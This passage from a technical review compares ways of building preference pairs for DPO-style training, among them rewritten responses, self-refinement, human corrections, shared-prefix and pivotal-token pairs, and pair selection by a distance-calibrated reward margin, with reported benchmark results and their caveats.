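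Suppose β is 0.1 and the loser's log-probability has fallen by 40 while the winner's hasn't changed. The DPO margin is then 4, and the pushes on both responses shrink to about 4% of their starting strength. DPO has nearly stopped training on this pair, although the policy has become no more likely to write the winner. Under APO-zero, the push on the loser falls to about 7% of its starting strength, but the push on the winner stays at full strength.

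A second version, APO-down, lowers the probability of both responses, but lowers the loser's more. It suits data whose winners are worse than what the policy already writes, as is probably true of many of the off-policy pairs. APO-zero suits data whose winners are better than the policy's usual output, such as winners edited by a stronger model.

### Results under two losses

The researchers trained each policy for 18 passes through its dataset, saved a copy after every pass and scored each copy on MixEval-Hard. The table gives the change in points from the original model's score of 41.45%, for the best of the 18 copies and for their average.

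| Pairs | DPO, best | DPO, average | APO-zero, best | APO-zero, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten | +0.55 | −1.68 | +7.65 | +2.93 |
| On-policy | +4.00 | +0.56 | +4.65 | +0.02 |
| Off-policy | +1.10 | −0.74 | +0.80 | −1.99 |
| Unedited GPT-4 | −5.00 | −6.94 | −1.70 | −2.72 |

The rewritten pairs, trained with APO-zero, produced the best policy in the study, which closed 45% of the gap between Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4 Turbo. But with DPO, the on-policy pairs did better by about 3.5 points. The researchers also split the pairs into single responses for KTO, a loss that learns from individual responses marked good or bad. The gains were then nearly equal, at 3.75 points for the rewritten data and 3.50 for the on-policy data.

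D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked the probabilities of held-out responses and found that DPO at first behaved like APO-zero and later like APO-down, which lowers the probability of the winning responses. This is harmful when the winners are better than what the policy itself writes, and APO-down did badly on the rewritten pairs, with an average change of −5.22 points. Jiang and colleagues may have had better results with DPO partly because they stopped before the later phase. They made one pass through UltraFeedback in about 480 updates, while D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, who used much smaller batches, made about 1,800 updates in each of their 18 passes. The models and learning rates also differed.

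### How firm is the lead?

The study's best evidence that matching matters comes from comparing the rewritten pairs with the unedited GPT-4 pairs. In both sets, the losers come from the same policy and the winners from the same stronger model, yet the rewritten pairs did better by 5.55 points with DPO and 9.35 with APO-zero. Weaker winning text doesn't explain why the unedited pairs failed. When the policy was trained to imitate only the winners, GPT-4 Turbo's own answers raised its best score by 2.45 points and the rewritten responses by only 0.65. The unedited answers were better examples to copy, but they did harm when training contrasted them with the policy's own responses. The researchers argue that contrastive training teaches the model every difference between the two texts, and most differences in the unedited pairs have little to do with quality.

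The lead over on-policy pairs is less secure, and matching probably does not explain it, since word overlap was only four points lower in the on-policy pairs than in the rewritten pairs. The more important difference may be that GPT-4 Turbo could add knowledge and corrections to the rewritten winners, while the policy could already write every on-policy winner. A developer who can afford a strong editor may still prefer the rewritten pairs, but the comparison does not separate the benefit of editing from the benefit of the editor's ability.

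Reporting the best of 18 copies also inflates the gains, because the researchers chose the best copy by its score on the test itself. If the scores varied at random around their average, the highest of 18 would exceed it by about 1.8 standard deviations, which is 3.6 points for the rewritten pairs with APO-zero and 3.0 for the on-policy pairs. The averages avoid this problem, and with APO-zero the rewritten pairs still average 2.9 points higher. The on-policy pairs did better on average with APO-down, and the rewritten pairs' APO-zero average is only 1.3 points above that.

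The researchers repeated the evaluation on a second version of MixEval-Hard with different questions. With APO-zero, the best scores were 5.95 points above the starting model for the rewritten pairs and 5.35 for the on-policy pairs. With DPO, the gains were 5.05 and 5.20, so the large reversal between the two losses almost disappeared. With APO-down, the rewritten pairs again led the on-policy pairs by an average of 1.3 points. All the averages come from one training run per setting, so they don't show how much results would vary between runs.

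The breakdown of the first version's results is another reason for caution. On its 988 questions, the best policy trained on rewritten pairs answered about 30 more correctly than the best one trained on on-policy pairs. About 18 of those 30 come from TriviaQA, a set of factual trivia questions. On DROP, a reading test, the policy trained on rewritten pairs scored 58.7%, below the on-policy one's 64.3%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 39.0%, below the 43.7% the model scored before training. The 29,000 edits are unlikely to have taught the model many new trivia answers, so part of the gain may have come from the model being more willing to answer, or answering in a form that the grader recognises more easily.

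The rewritten pairs also have no lead on the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score. With APO-zero, the score rose by 5.08 points for the rewritten pairs and 5.51 for the on-policy pairs. With APO-down, it rose by 7.63 for the on-policy pairs. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give more weight to MixEval-Hard because it has known answers. They also suspect that the length correction fails when a model's answers are consistently longer than the comparison model's, because there are then no short answers from which to estimate the effect of length.

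### A model that edits its own failures

Using the policy as its own editor reduces the advantage that a stronger model brings. *SPaR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to instructions with several requirements, where a response can fail on a small detail. One example is an instruction to write a story that ends with a particular sentence. Two separate samples may tell different stories, such as Little Red Riding Hood and Hansel and Gretel, although only the last sentence determines which response is correct.

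Their system uses two copies of one model, an actor that writes responses and a refiner that judges and corrects them. The refiner judges each response several times and takes a majority vote to find those that fail to follow the instructions. It then proposes several corrections and judges each one. If none passes, it corrects those corrections, following several branches until a response succeeds. The failed original and the successful revision form a rewritten pair for DPO. Each of the three rounds uses 10,000 prompts and also trains the refiner on its successful work.

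Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of incidental differences in two artificial tasks. In one, the model had to write a letter a specified number of times, in either case. The losing responses were all lowercase. The winning responses were all correct, and were lowercase in one half of the experiment and uppercase in the other. The policy trained with uppercase winners quickly learned to write in uppercase but became less accurate at counting than the policy trained with lowercase winners. More data can't remove this kind of consistent bias, because case predicted every label when the winners were uppercase.

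The other task was to write a story with a given first and last sentence. The losing response lacked one of these sentences. The winning response had both, and told either the same story or a different one. Policies trained on pairs with the same story improved, while those trained on pairs with different stories became less accurate than the model they started from. The variance calculation for random differences predicts only slower learning, so changing the story must have done more than add noise to the labels. A likely reason is that most of each update went to the story text and disturbed the model's handling of the rest. These tasks isolate incidental differences better than the chat experiments do, because the researchers decided exactly what changed and always knew which response was correct.

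The effect also appeared in realistic tests, though it was smaller. IFEval uses software to check whether a response follows verifiable instructions, such as a required number of words, so no judge model can favour long answers. After three rounds, the Llama 3 8B policy satisfied every requirement in 78.0% of IFEval's 541 prompts under strict checking. Leaving out the refinement step lowered that score by 2.6 points, or about 14 prompts. On FollowBench, which includes more subjective requirements, it lowered the score by 3.1 points, to below the model's score before preference training.

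Here too, the refined pairs were only modestly closer than separate samples, with an average text similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.85. The tree search also finds successful responses to prompts on which ordinary sampling may fail, which gives the policy harder examples to learn from. When Cheng and colleagues replaced it with a simpler procedure, the IFEval score fell by 2.0 points, nearly as much as it did without refinement.

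The smaller models relied partly on a stronger one, since GPT-4o Mini supplied judgments and corrections for the refiner's initial training. Llama 3 70B Instruct started in both roles without that training. Its average over four IFEval measures rose from 83.4% to 86.1%, and its FollowBench score rose from 70.8% to 74.3%. It is the largest model tested, but the researchers compared refined pairs with separate samples only on smaller models. The labels also contain errors. On a test set, the final 8-billion-parameter refiner accepted 90.5% of its own corrections, while GPT-4o accepted 79.0% of them.

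### Corrections by people

Human editors made rewritten pairs before either of the August 2024 studies. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to correct false statements in a model's descriptions of images. The responses averaged 64 words and between two and three corrections each. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

Yu and colleagues intended corrections to separate the preferred behaviour from the consistent bias and random noise described earlier. They argue that correcting a response can also be clearer for the annotator than choosing between two. If one description gives the wrong number of people and another gives the wrong time on a clock, annotators may disagree about which is better, but each error has a definite correction. This clarity partly offsets the extra effort of writing a correction.

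Their loss gives the corrected words more weight, as BMC later did, but with a fixed multiplier. It multiplies the log-probabilities of the corrected words by γ, which is greater than 1, adds those of the unchanged words, and divides the sum by the weighted length. This keeps longer responses from getting a larger total just because of their length.

In a human evaluation of 146 responses, training on 1,400 corrected responses reduced the share with invented objects from 33.6% to 21.9%. The share was 37.7% for LLaVA-RLHF, which used about 10,000 annotated comparisons but started from a different model. Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned their model on a set of accurate image questions and stopped cropping training images, because cropping can remove objects that the accompanying text mentions. They found that the fine-tuning alone reduced false statements considerably, so we can't tell from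 the total improvement how much the corrected pairs contributed. The model's scores also fell by about 4 points for detailed description and about 6 points for complex reasoning.

Meta collected corrections on a larger scale for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators first chose between responses from two models, then edited the preferred response or told the model how to improve it. Some prompts therefore had three ranked responses: the edited version, the original winner and the loser. The first two form a rewritten pair, while the loser came from another model. For training, Meta kept pairs whose winner was rated "better" or "significantly better" and discarded those with similar responses. This filter favours large improvements over small corrections, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues read Meta's procedure as an attempt to widen the quality gap.

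### Rewriting in later models

Liquid AI used CLAIR to train its LFM2 models, which range from 350 million to 8.3 billion parameters. According to *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), the company sampled five responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned model, added the existing reference responses, and had several judge models score them all. The highest-scoring response became the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser. For instruction-following prompts, an editor then improved the winner. The full preference dataset contained about 700,000 conversations.

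In the original CLAIR method, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues edited the losing response, which made the two texts similar. The LFM2 developers' description suggests that they instead edited the best response and kept the worst as its partner. If so, the edit raised the winner's quality without bringing the texts closer together. The developers trained with length-normalised versions of DPO and APO-zero, sometimes in combination.

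The 1.2-billion-parameter LFM2 scored 74.9% on IFEval, slightly above the 74.0% of the larger Qwen3 1.7B, and the 2.6-billion-parameter LFM2 scored 79.6%. *LFM2 Technical Report* credits CLAIR for these results, but it gives no scores for the same models trained without the edited responses. The models also differ from their competitors in architecture and all their other training data. The comparison is therefore evidence that the method is practical, but it doesn't show that the method caused the lead.

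The developers of Olmo 3 chose unedited pairs instead. *Olmo 3* describes widening the quality gap as critical to the value of its preference data, which seems to conflict with the damage from unedited GPT-4 pairs in D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' experiment. One difference is that the losing responses in the unedited GPT-4 pairs came from the policy, so training made the policy's normal way of writing less likely along with its mistakes. In Olmo 3's source-labelled pairs, the losing responses came from a much weaker model, so the policy could move away from that model's habits with less damage to its own.

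## Does it help if the two responses share their beginning?

Sharing a beginning helps in mathematics and multi-turn agent tasks, but mainly when the two responses split at a step that changes the outcome. To make a shared-prefix pair, developers fix the opening of a response, have the policy continue it several times, and pair a continuation that ends well with one that ends badly. The policy can write both continuations, so any gain doesn't depend on a stronger editor, whereas gains from rewritten pairs may.

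### A solution that goes wrong at the third step

Suppose a shop buys 40 notebooks at £3 each, sells 30 of them at £5 each and sells the rest at £2 each. Asked for the profit, a policy writes:

- Step 1: The notebooks cost 40 × 3 = £120.
- Step 2: The first 30 bring in 30 × 5 = £150.
- Step 3: The rest bring in 40 × 2 = £80.
- Step 4: The profit is 150 + 80 − 120 = £110.

Step 3 counts all 40 notebooks instead of the remaining 10. The developer keeps the first two steps and samples new continuations. One begins "The other 10 bring in 10 × 2 = £20" and reaches the right answer, £50. This continuation becomes the winner and the original steps 3 and 4 become the loser. The first two steps are identical in both responses, so their gradients cancel. In a separately written pair, DPO would also lower the probability of the correct arithmetic in those steps.

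A developer can find the split without reading the solution, by sampling continuations from the end of each step and counting how many reach the right answer. Suppose the policy reaches it in 7 of 10 continuations after step 1, 7 of 10 after step 2, and 1 of 10 after step 3. The drop shows that the solution went wrong in step 3.

### From the first wrong step to a single token

In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) had a policy write solutions in numbered steps to problems with known answers. When the answer was wrong, GPT-4 or a person checked the steps in order and recorded the first mistake. The policy then continued from the step before the mistake, and the researchers kept continuations that reached the known answer. Training compared the first step of such a continuation, as the winner, with the mistaken step, as the loser. A solution can reach the right answer despite a bad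 step, so the winning steps may need a further check.

After training on 5,000 pairs, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model scored 55.8% on the MATH test, compared with 55.0% after ordinary DPO and 54.8% before either kind of training. A 72-billion-parameter model scored 64.1%, compared with 62.5% and 61.7%. MATH has 5,000 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and the smaller model's lead over DPO could be chance. When GPT-4 wrote the winning steps, the smaller model scored 55.1%. Lai and colleagues attribute the lower score to the model assigning low probability to GPT-4's wording, but this difference could also be chance.

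Tree search replaces the person or GPT-4 with repeated sampling. The policy branches at many points, and each partial solution gets a value for how promising it is. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), MCTS-DPO takes these values from the model's own evaluations and pairs high-value steps with low-value ones. *TPO* (2024) learns from a ranking of many branches and gives more weight to the steps that distinguish them. Xu, Mao and colleagues use scores for every step in *Full-Step-DPO*, because Step-DPO uses only the first wrong step.

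*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Microsoft, 2024) describes pivotal token search, which narrows the difference between the two responses to a single token. A token is pivotal if it sharply changes the chance of a correct answer. The method estimates this chance at both ends of a solution by sampling continuations and checking their answers. If the two estimates differ by more than a threshold, it divides the solution and repeats the test on each part, until a part shows little change or contains only one token. For a 300-token solution with one pivotal token, this takes about ten estimates instead of 300. The search can miss two tokens whose effects cancel, such as one that raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8 and a later one that lowers it back to 0.5.

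In one example, GPT-4o initially had a 31% chance of solving a problem. The word "negative" made success likely, but a later token, "(a)", lowered the chance again. If this solution were the preferred response in ordinary DPO, training would strongly reinforce "(a)" because the model had given it a probability of only 0.12. Pivotal token search avoids this by building pairs of single tokens that follow the same opening, one that raises the chance of success and one that lowers it.

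Many pivotal tokens aren't mistakes. In one algebra problem, the model could correctly either cross-multiply or multiply both sides by each denominator, but it succeeded more often when it cross-multiplied.

Microsoft trained the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 on about 250,000 pivotal-token pairs, then on about 850,000 pairs of full responses judged by GPT-4o. It also tested each stage on its own. The scores are percentages.

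| Test | Before DPO | Pivotal tokens only | Full responses only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

Nearly all the improvement in mathematics came from the pivotal tokens, while the full responses helped more on Arena-Hard. However, the two datasets also differed in size, prompts and labelling. Most of the pivotal-token labels came from known answers or software tests, whereas GPT-4o judged the full responses and also wrote some of them.

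### Reasoning models and agents since 2025

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GPO*, give each reasoning step a score:

gain of step i = P(correct | steps 1 to i) − P(correct | steps 1 to i − 1)

They estimate each probability from four sampled continuations and choose the step with the largest gain. The policy then continues from that step to produce one better and one worse ending. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with DPO on these pairs scored 86.8% on a 500-problem version of MATH, compared with 82.4% for ordinary DPO. The gains on six other tests ranged from about 1 to 7 points. The method also beat ordinary DPO on MATH for models of up to 70 billion parameters, a size at which there are few results on pair construction.

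Four samples give a rough estimate, with a standard error of 25 percentage points if the true chance of success is 50%. Results improved with more samples, up to about 12 per step. To check the chosen steps, the researchers showed 50 students five solutions and asked them to pick the most critical of four steps in each. Between 44% and 88% of the students picked the same step as the method, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

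For an agent, such as a model that searches the web or operates software, the shared beginning can be a situation instead of a text. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes pairs of actions for a web agent, taken from different attempts that had reached the same state of the same page. An automatic checker passed one action in each pair and failed the other. At each of an expert's recorded steps, *Agentic-DPO* (2026) samples four actions from the current policy and pairs the expert's action with a different one that the policy was likely to take.

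Matching failed attempts with successful ones can leave little data. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) had 161 pairs left after filtering out identical actions and near-duplicates. Its first version used a shorter system prompt in the pairs than the agent received in operation, and the agent's reward fell. The shared opening probably needs to match what the model sees in operation.

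The first mistake doesn't always decide an agent's result. *BranPO* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cut a search agent's runs just before the final answer and sampled 32 new endings for each. The share of questions with at least one correct ending was 10% to 25% higher than the success rate of a single ending, so many runs that seemed likely to fail could still succeed. The researchers therefore look for a split near the end of a run. On hard questions and failed runs, they move the cut back one step at a time until a new ending reverses the result or the sampling budget runs out.

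BranPO averaged an F1 score of 53.2 over four question-answering tests, while Tree-GRPO, the method from *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), averaged 48.1. F1 measures word overlap with the reference answer. Both methods use reinforcement learning, but both papers derive a close link to DPO. BranPO raises the probability of successful continuations after the split and lowers that of failed ones, given the same history.

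Responses that share an opening can still differ in incidental ways. When Zhao and colleagues cut runs near the end, the successful continuations tended to be the ones that kept searching, so training could teach the agent to search even when it already had the answer. They had to detect the redundant searches and exclude them from training.

### The shared opening or the exact label?

Unlike ordinary DPO, Step-DPO uses responses that share an opening and labels one step instead of a whole solution. *SafeBranch* (2026) makes both changes too, in training agents to avoid danger in physical or simulated surroundings. It kept the DPO loss and changed only the pairs. Pairs of complete safe and unsafe runs left the agent close to its untrained baseline, even when both runs had completed the task, while pairs that split at a safety-critical step improved the agent. Those pairs shared a situation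 and also isolated the decision that mattered, so either property could explain the gain.

An experiment by Yu and colleagues comes closer to separating the two. Using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from scores for single responses, they restarted from part of a solution but chose the restart point at random. On MATH, ordinary PPO scored 79.6%, random restarts 79.9%, and restarts from the step with the largest gain 87.9%. Restarting therefore added almost nothing unless it came at the right point. PPO doesn't compare pairs, so the result may not carry over fully to DPO, but it fits the slightly worse results that Jiang and colleagues got when they paired a winner with the policy's own continuation of the winner's opening.

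*Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) kept the shared openings and varied which actions received credit for a branch's result. Its method normally credits only the actions after the split. When the researchers also spread the credit over the shared opening, the success rate fell from 93.8% to 88.3%. A control with shuffled credit scored 87.5%, so the branch results seem to have held almost no useful information about the opening.

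One result favours the shared opening itself. *Z-1* (2026) trained a robot to turn on a tap using GRPO, which compares several attempts at one task with their average. Separate attempts can differ in how the arm approaches the tap, and this variation obscures the effect of the later movements. Training on attempts that branched from a shared beginning worked better than training on separate ones. A tree with several split points gave the highest final success rate but made training less stable. The comparison covers one task and apparently one run of each method, so it's much weaker evidence than the random restarts.

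On balance, the exact label probably matters more than the shared opening. But the two are hard to separate in practice, because most of these methods sample from a shared opening to find out which step decided the result.

### What a fixed opening leaves out

The notebook problem has a neater solution. The shop makes £2 on each of 30 notebooks and loses £1 on each of the other 10, so the profit is 60 − 10 = £50. A model can't learn this method from a pair in which both responses open with "The notebooks cost 40 × 3 = £120", because that opening is the first step of a different method.

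*CPL* (2024) similarly objects that methods which look for the first error explore too little of the range of possible solutions. It searches over steps in a plan and gives more weight to pairs in which the choice makes a larger difference. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* trains on the choice of strategy first and can add Step-DPO afterwards. Pivotal token search can also reach the choice of plan if the split comes early enough, as the cross-multiplication example shows.

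If several approaches work but each pair rewards only one of them, training can narrow what a policy learns, even when the responses split early. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) compares several branches from the same state and trains the agent towards a distribution over all the successful branches.

Open-ended writing is a harder case. An essay may be dull because of its structure, tone and many small choices rather than a single mistake. Developers also have no answer key for checking which continuations succeeded, and using a judge model instead would add noise to every estimate. Microsoft used pivotal token search only on questions whose answers it could check and that the model got right between 20% and 80% of the time. On easier and harder questions, few tokens make much difference.

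The sampling also takes longer than writing two responses. Yu and colleagues report that their method took 1.8 times as long to prepare data for DPO and 1.9 times as long to train with PPO. Such a dataset becomes less useful when the policy changes, since a token that was pivotal for one model may not be for another.

### How early does the winner become clear?

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut off the ends of both responses in three public preference datasets and trained models on what was left. The table shows reward models' accuracy on RewardBench for each training dataset. The last column is the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score of Llama 3.1 8B after DPO on the Skywork data, judged by GPT-4o. All figures are percentages.

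| Part of each response kept | Skywork | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.9 | 73.9 | 66.0 | 24.9 |
| First 50% | 75.9 | 73.3 | 72.2 | 25.2 |
| First 40% | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.7 | 24.9 |
| First 33% | 70.0 | 70.2 | 62.4 | 23.5 |
| First 25% | 69.9 | 63.6 | 55.6 | 21.1 |

Removing half of every response barely hurt the overall scores, and it improved the reward model trained on RLHFlow. DPO trained on only the first quarter of each response did no better than the original model, which scored 21.5%. In a separate test on UltraFeedback, reward models trained on only the first tenth of each response averaged 70.5% accuracy, compared with 88% for full responses and 50% for guessing.

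Some large changes don't show in the overall scores. Training the Skywork reward model on only the first half of each response lowered its accuracy on RewardBench's ordinary chat comparisons from 80.7% to 73.2%, but raised its accuracy on reasoning from 70.4% to 77.7%. The second half of the responses therefore affected what the model learned, improving its accuracy on chat and reducing it on reasoning.

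Policies show the same concentration in the first tokens. Qi and colleagues compared a DPO-trained Llama 3 8B model with its reference model at each position in a response and found that the two differed most at the start and much less later on. They then let the trained model write only the beginning and the reference model write the rest. At a given distance from the reference model, this gave a higher reward than blending the two models' probabilities throughout the response.

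The opening of a response can show which of the pair is better, as when one begins by wrongly stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. In separately written pairs, the opening can also reveal which model wrote the response, so an early signal isn't necessarily about quality. Qi and colleagues warn that training on shortened responses may raise scores while moving the model further from what people value.

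This suggests splitting shared-prefix pairs at more than one depth. A late split removes differences in the opening, where ordinary pairs carry most of their signal. Removing them helps if the signal was a stock phrase, but hurts if it was the choice of approach or the decision to refuse. Late splits could also help models learn what they seem to learn poorly from ordinary pairs, such as getting the third step of a calculation right. This is an inference, since the truncation experiments used no shared-prefix pairs.

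### Finding the important words without a shared opening

The remaining option is to keep separately written pairs and estimate which words led to the preference. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (2025) describes two such methods. TIS-DPO weights each token's contribution to the loss by its estimated importance, and SparsePO learns a mask that leaves many tokens with little or no influence.

*Phi-4 Technical Report* discusses another approach, which trains an extra model on wrong solutions and uses it to identify tokens that probably contributed to failure. Suppose this model gives "40" a probability of 0.6 at the start of the notebook calculation's third step, while an ordinary model gives it 0.2. The difference suggests that the token contributed to the error, and DPO can then penalise it more than the correct steps before it. The developers of this approach had difficulty applying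 it to winning responses, whereas pivotal token search finds both helpful and harmful tokens.

The word weights in Jiang and colleagues' BMC method need no extra model, and they improved results on both separately written and rewritten pairs. They favour tokens to which the policy gives a low probability, but these aren't always important. In Microsoft's GPT-4o example, many tokens had a much lower probability than "negative", the word that turned the solution towards the correct answer, but most of them had little effect on whether the solution succeeded.

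## Does the closeness of the pair matter, or the quality of its responses?

Both matter, but closeness helps only when one response is still clearly better than the other. When researchers choose pairs from a pool of separately written responses, pairs with similar wording and a clear quality gap tend to train better policies than pairs with the widest gap. Pairs chosen for similarity alone produce little improvement. Using better winning responses often brings a larger gain than selecting pairs by similarity or quality gap, at least when a judge model compares chat answers. A policy can improve from pairs in which both responses are worse than what it already writes, although some datasets labelled by source have made policies worse.

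Most of the experiments here keep the same responses and DPO loss and change only which responses are paired. This avoids the main difficulty in interpreting the rewriting experiments, where an editor improved the text while also making the two responses more alike.

### Quality gap divided by distance

Huang and Goyal combine quality and closeness in one number, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM):

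DCRM = (σ(r_Δ) − 0.5) / (e_Δ + p_Δ + 1)

Here r_Δ is the reward margin according to a reward model, e_Δ is the edit distance in tokens, and p_Δ is the absolute difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. Subtracting 0.5 makes the numerator zero when the two scores are equal, and adding 1 prevents division by zero.

Suppose a prompt asks how to descale a kettle. In one pair, the responses come from two different models. They are 400 tokens apart in edit distance and 50 apart in log-probability, and their reward margin is 0.04. That margin gives a numerator of about 0.01, so the DCRM is 0.01/(400 + 50 + 1), or about 0.000022. In another pair, both responses give the same steps in similar words, but one recommends too much vinegar. They are 60 tokens apart in edit distance and 20 apart in log-probability, and their reward margin is 0.02. Their DCRM is 0.005/(60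 + 20 + 1), or about 0.000062, which is nearly three times the first pair's even though the reward margin is half as large.

The measure has obvious weaknesses. It penalizes every changed word, including the words that make the winner better, and it adds token counts to log-probabilities, which have different units. It also doesn't account for how good the winner is, because raising both scores by the same amount leaves the margin unchanged.

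Huang and Goyal calculated DCRM for the datasets described earlier, which they built by pairing either one model's best and worst responses or one response from each of two models. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B Chat, with DCRM in hundred-thousandths and win rates in percent. GPT-4o mini was the judge, so the win rates aren't comparable with those from other studies.

| Training pairs | DCRM | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
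|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.6 | 8.9 |
| Llama 2's own best and worst | 4.54 | 22.4 | 16.7 |
| Gemma's best and worst | 2.87 | 15.9 | 11.6 |
| Mistral's best and worst | 1.59 | 15.5 | 10.4 |
| One from each of Gemma and Mistral, reward model decides | 1.13 | 14.1 | 10.6 |
| The same pairs, Gemma always wins | 0.43 | 13.3 | 6.7 |

Across a wider set of datasets, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the gain on AlpacaEval 2. For its separate parts, the correlations were −0.51 for edit distance, −0.55 for the log-probability difference and 0.43 for the reward margin. Datasets with closer pairs tended to produce better policies, and closeness predicted the gain at least as well as the quality gap did.

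The combined measure does only slightly better than its parts, and the calculation covers only 13 kinds of dataset, eight of which Huang and Goyal created by selecting pairs with DCRM or some of its parts. The correlation was 0.49 for Arena-Hard and only 0.20 for MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation.

Which model wrote the responses can matter more than DCRM. Llama 3.2 1B scored 22.8% on AlpacaEval 2 after training on its own best and worst responses, and 27.8% after training on those of the larger Llama 3 8B, even though the second dataset had about half the DCRM (3.81 compared with 7.53). The larger model's responses were probably better text for the small model to learn from, and DCRM doesn't measure that.

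### Choosing closer pairs from the same pool

A fairer test keeps the pool of responses fixed and changes only the rule for choosing a pair. Huang and Goyal did this with pools of five responses from each of two models. They compared the results of choosing each prompt's mixed pair by highest DCRM and by largest reward margin. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 1B and the pool from Gemma and Mistral.

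| Rule for choosing the pair | Edit distance | Reward margin | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample from each model | 542 | 0.020 | 20.0 | 13.6 |
| Largest margin | 495 | 0.038 | 21.7 | 17.8 |
| Highest DCRM | 374 | 0.032 | 24.5 | 19.2 |

The pairs with the highest DCRM had a smaller quality gap than the pairs with the largest margin, yet they produced the better policy. Their advantage on AlpacaEval 2 was 2.8 points for this model, 1.7 for Gemma 2B and 0.6 for Llama 2 7B. With 805 test prompts, none of these differences is conclusive by itself, but all three favour the DCRM pairs. On Arena-Hard, Llama 2 did slightly worse with the DCRM pairs. Selection by edit distance also favours short responses, so part of the benefit could come from length, but the trained Llama 2 policy did not write shorter answers.

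When one model had written all the responses, the benefit was less consistent. Choosing pairs by DCRM instead of by margin raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 22.8% to 24.8% for Llama 3.2 1B trained on its own responses, but only from 22.36% to 22.41% for Llama 2. Huang and Goyal suspect that Llama 2's samples were so similar that choosing among them could help little.

They then removed each part of the measure in turn, using Llama 2's own responses. Without the reward margin, the rule picks the closest pair, and the policy scored 14.8%, barely above the 12.6% it had before training. Jiang and colleagues also got a poor result from the closest sixth of UltraFeedback pairs. Removing the log-probability difference changed little. Removing the edit distance raised the AlpacaEval 2 score to 24.0% but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 16.1% to 14.6%, so it's unclear how much similar wording contributed.

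### What a policy copies when one source always wins

Training on pairs in which Gemma's response was always preferred to Mistral's changed Llama 2's style. Huang and Goyal counted how often each token appeared in Llama 2's answers before and after training. Five of the ten tokens that increased most were parts of emojis, and most of the others were asterisks used for bold text and bullet points. The same kinds of token were more common in Gemma's responses than in Mistral's. Llama 2's answers also became more than a fifth shorter. Its raw win rate fell from 10.4% to 9.0%, although its length-controlled score rose slightly.

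The result for Llama 3.2 1B is uncertain, because the paper gives the model's length-controlled score as 10.3% in one table and 17.8% in another. The model scored 14.2% before training, so the tables disagree on whether training raised or lowered the score. The lower figure matches the appendix entry for a different pair of models, Gemma and Llama 3 8B, so the higher one may be correct.

In a second test, human solutions to grade-school math problems were always preferred over Llama 2's own. Training on these pairs lowered Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of such problems, from 23.9% to 18.2%. The preferred solutions contained more digits, and the trained model also wrote more digits, in repetitive sentences full of meaningless calculations.

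To measure the problem more generally, Huang and Goyal asked GPT-4o mini to name the three most prominent differences between the responses in each of 200 pairs, and counted how many were worth learning, such as greater truthfulness in the winner. The share worth learning was 41.8% in pairs from Llama 2 itself and 36.3% in pairs that Gemma always won. They then compared the policy's answers before and after training in the same way. The share was 29.8% for the policy trained on its own responses and 18.8% for the one trained on pairs that Gemma always won. The gap was therefore twice as large in the policies' behaviour (11 points) as in the data (5.5 points).

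### How good is the winner?

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* offers a formula that helps to explain these habits. If π_w(y | x) is the probability of response y among the winning responses to a prompt and π_l(y | x) is its probability among the losing ones, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

π_DPO(y | x) ∝ (π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x))^(1/β) · π_ref(y | x)

The derivation assumes that the winner and the loser are independent draws, so its result applies to separately written pairs. It doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model. The result is that DPO multiplies the reference model's probability for a response by a factor that depends on how much more often that response wins than loses.

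The formula applies equally to quality and style. In the earlier example, 80% of winning responses and 30% of losing ones use bullet points. If the reference model uses them half the time, the responses don't differ in any other way, and β is 1, the ideal policy uses bullet points about 90% of the time. With β at 0.1, the factor is raised to the tenth power and the policy uses them practically every time. Actual training moves toward this ideal but stops well before reaching it.

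If the losing responses come from the reference model and β is 1, their distribution cancels with the reference model's, and the ideal policy reproduces the winners. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* takes this as a sign that the winners' quality limits what DPO can achieve. The losers should matter less, because their distribution can change a lot where winners are rare with little effect on the resulting policy. For instance, a policy that never writes gibberish learns little from gibberish added to the losing responses.

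A related theorem covers training in which the winners stay fixed and new losers are continually sampled from the current policy. For small β, the update is close to ordinary imitation of the winners, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Pushing down a policy's own random samples has no average effect on their probabilities, because common responses are pushed down more often but by less. Only the push towards the winners remains. In a test on UltraFeedback, this kind of training scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% for imitation. The theorem doesn't cover losers written once before training, as in D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' dataset of unedited GPT-4 winners, where imitating the winners helped but training on the contrast between winners and losers did harm.

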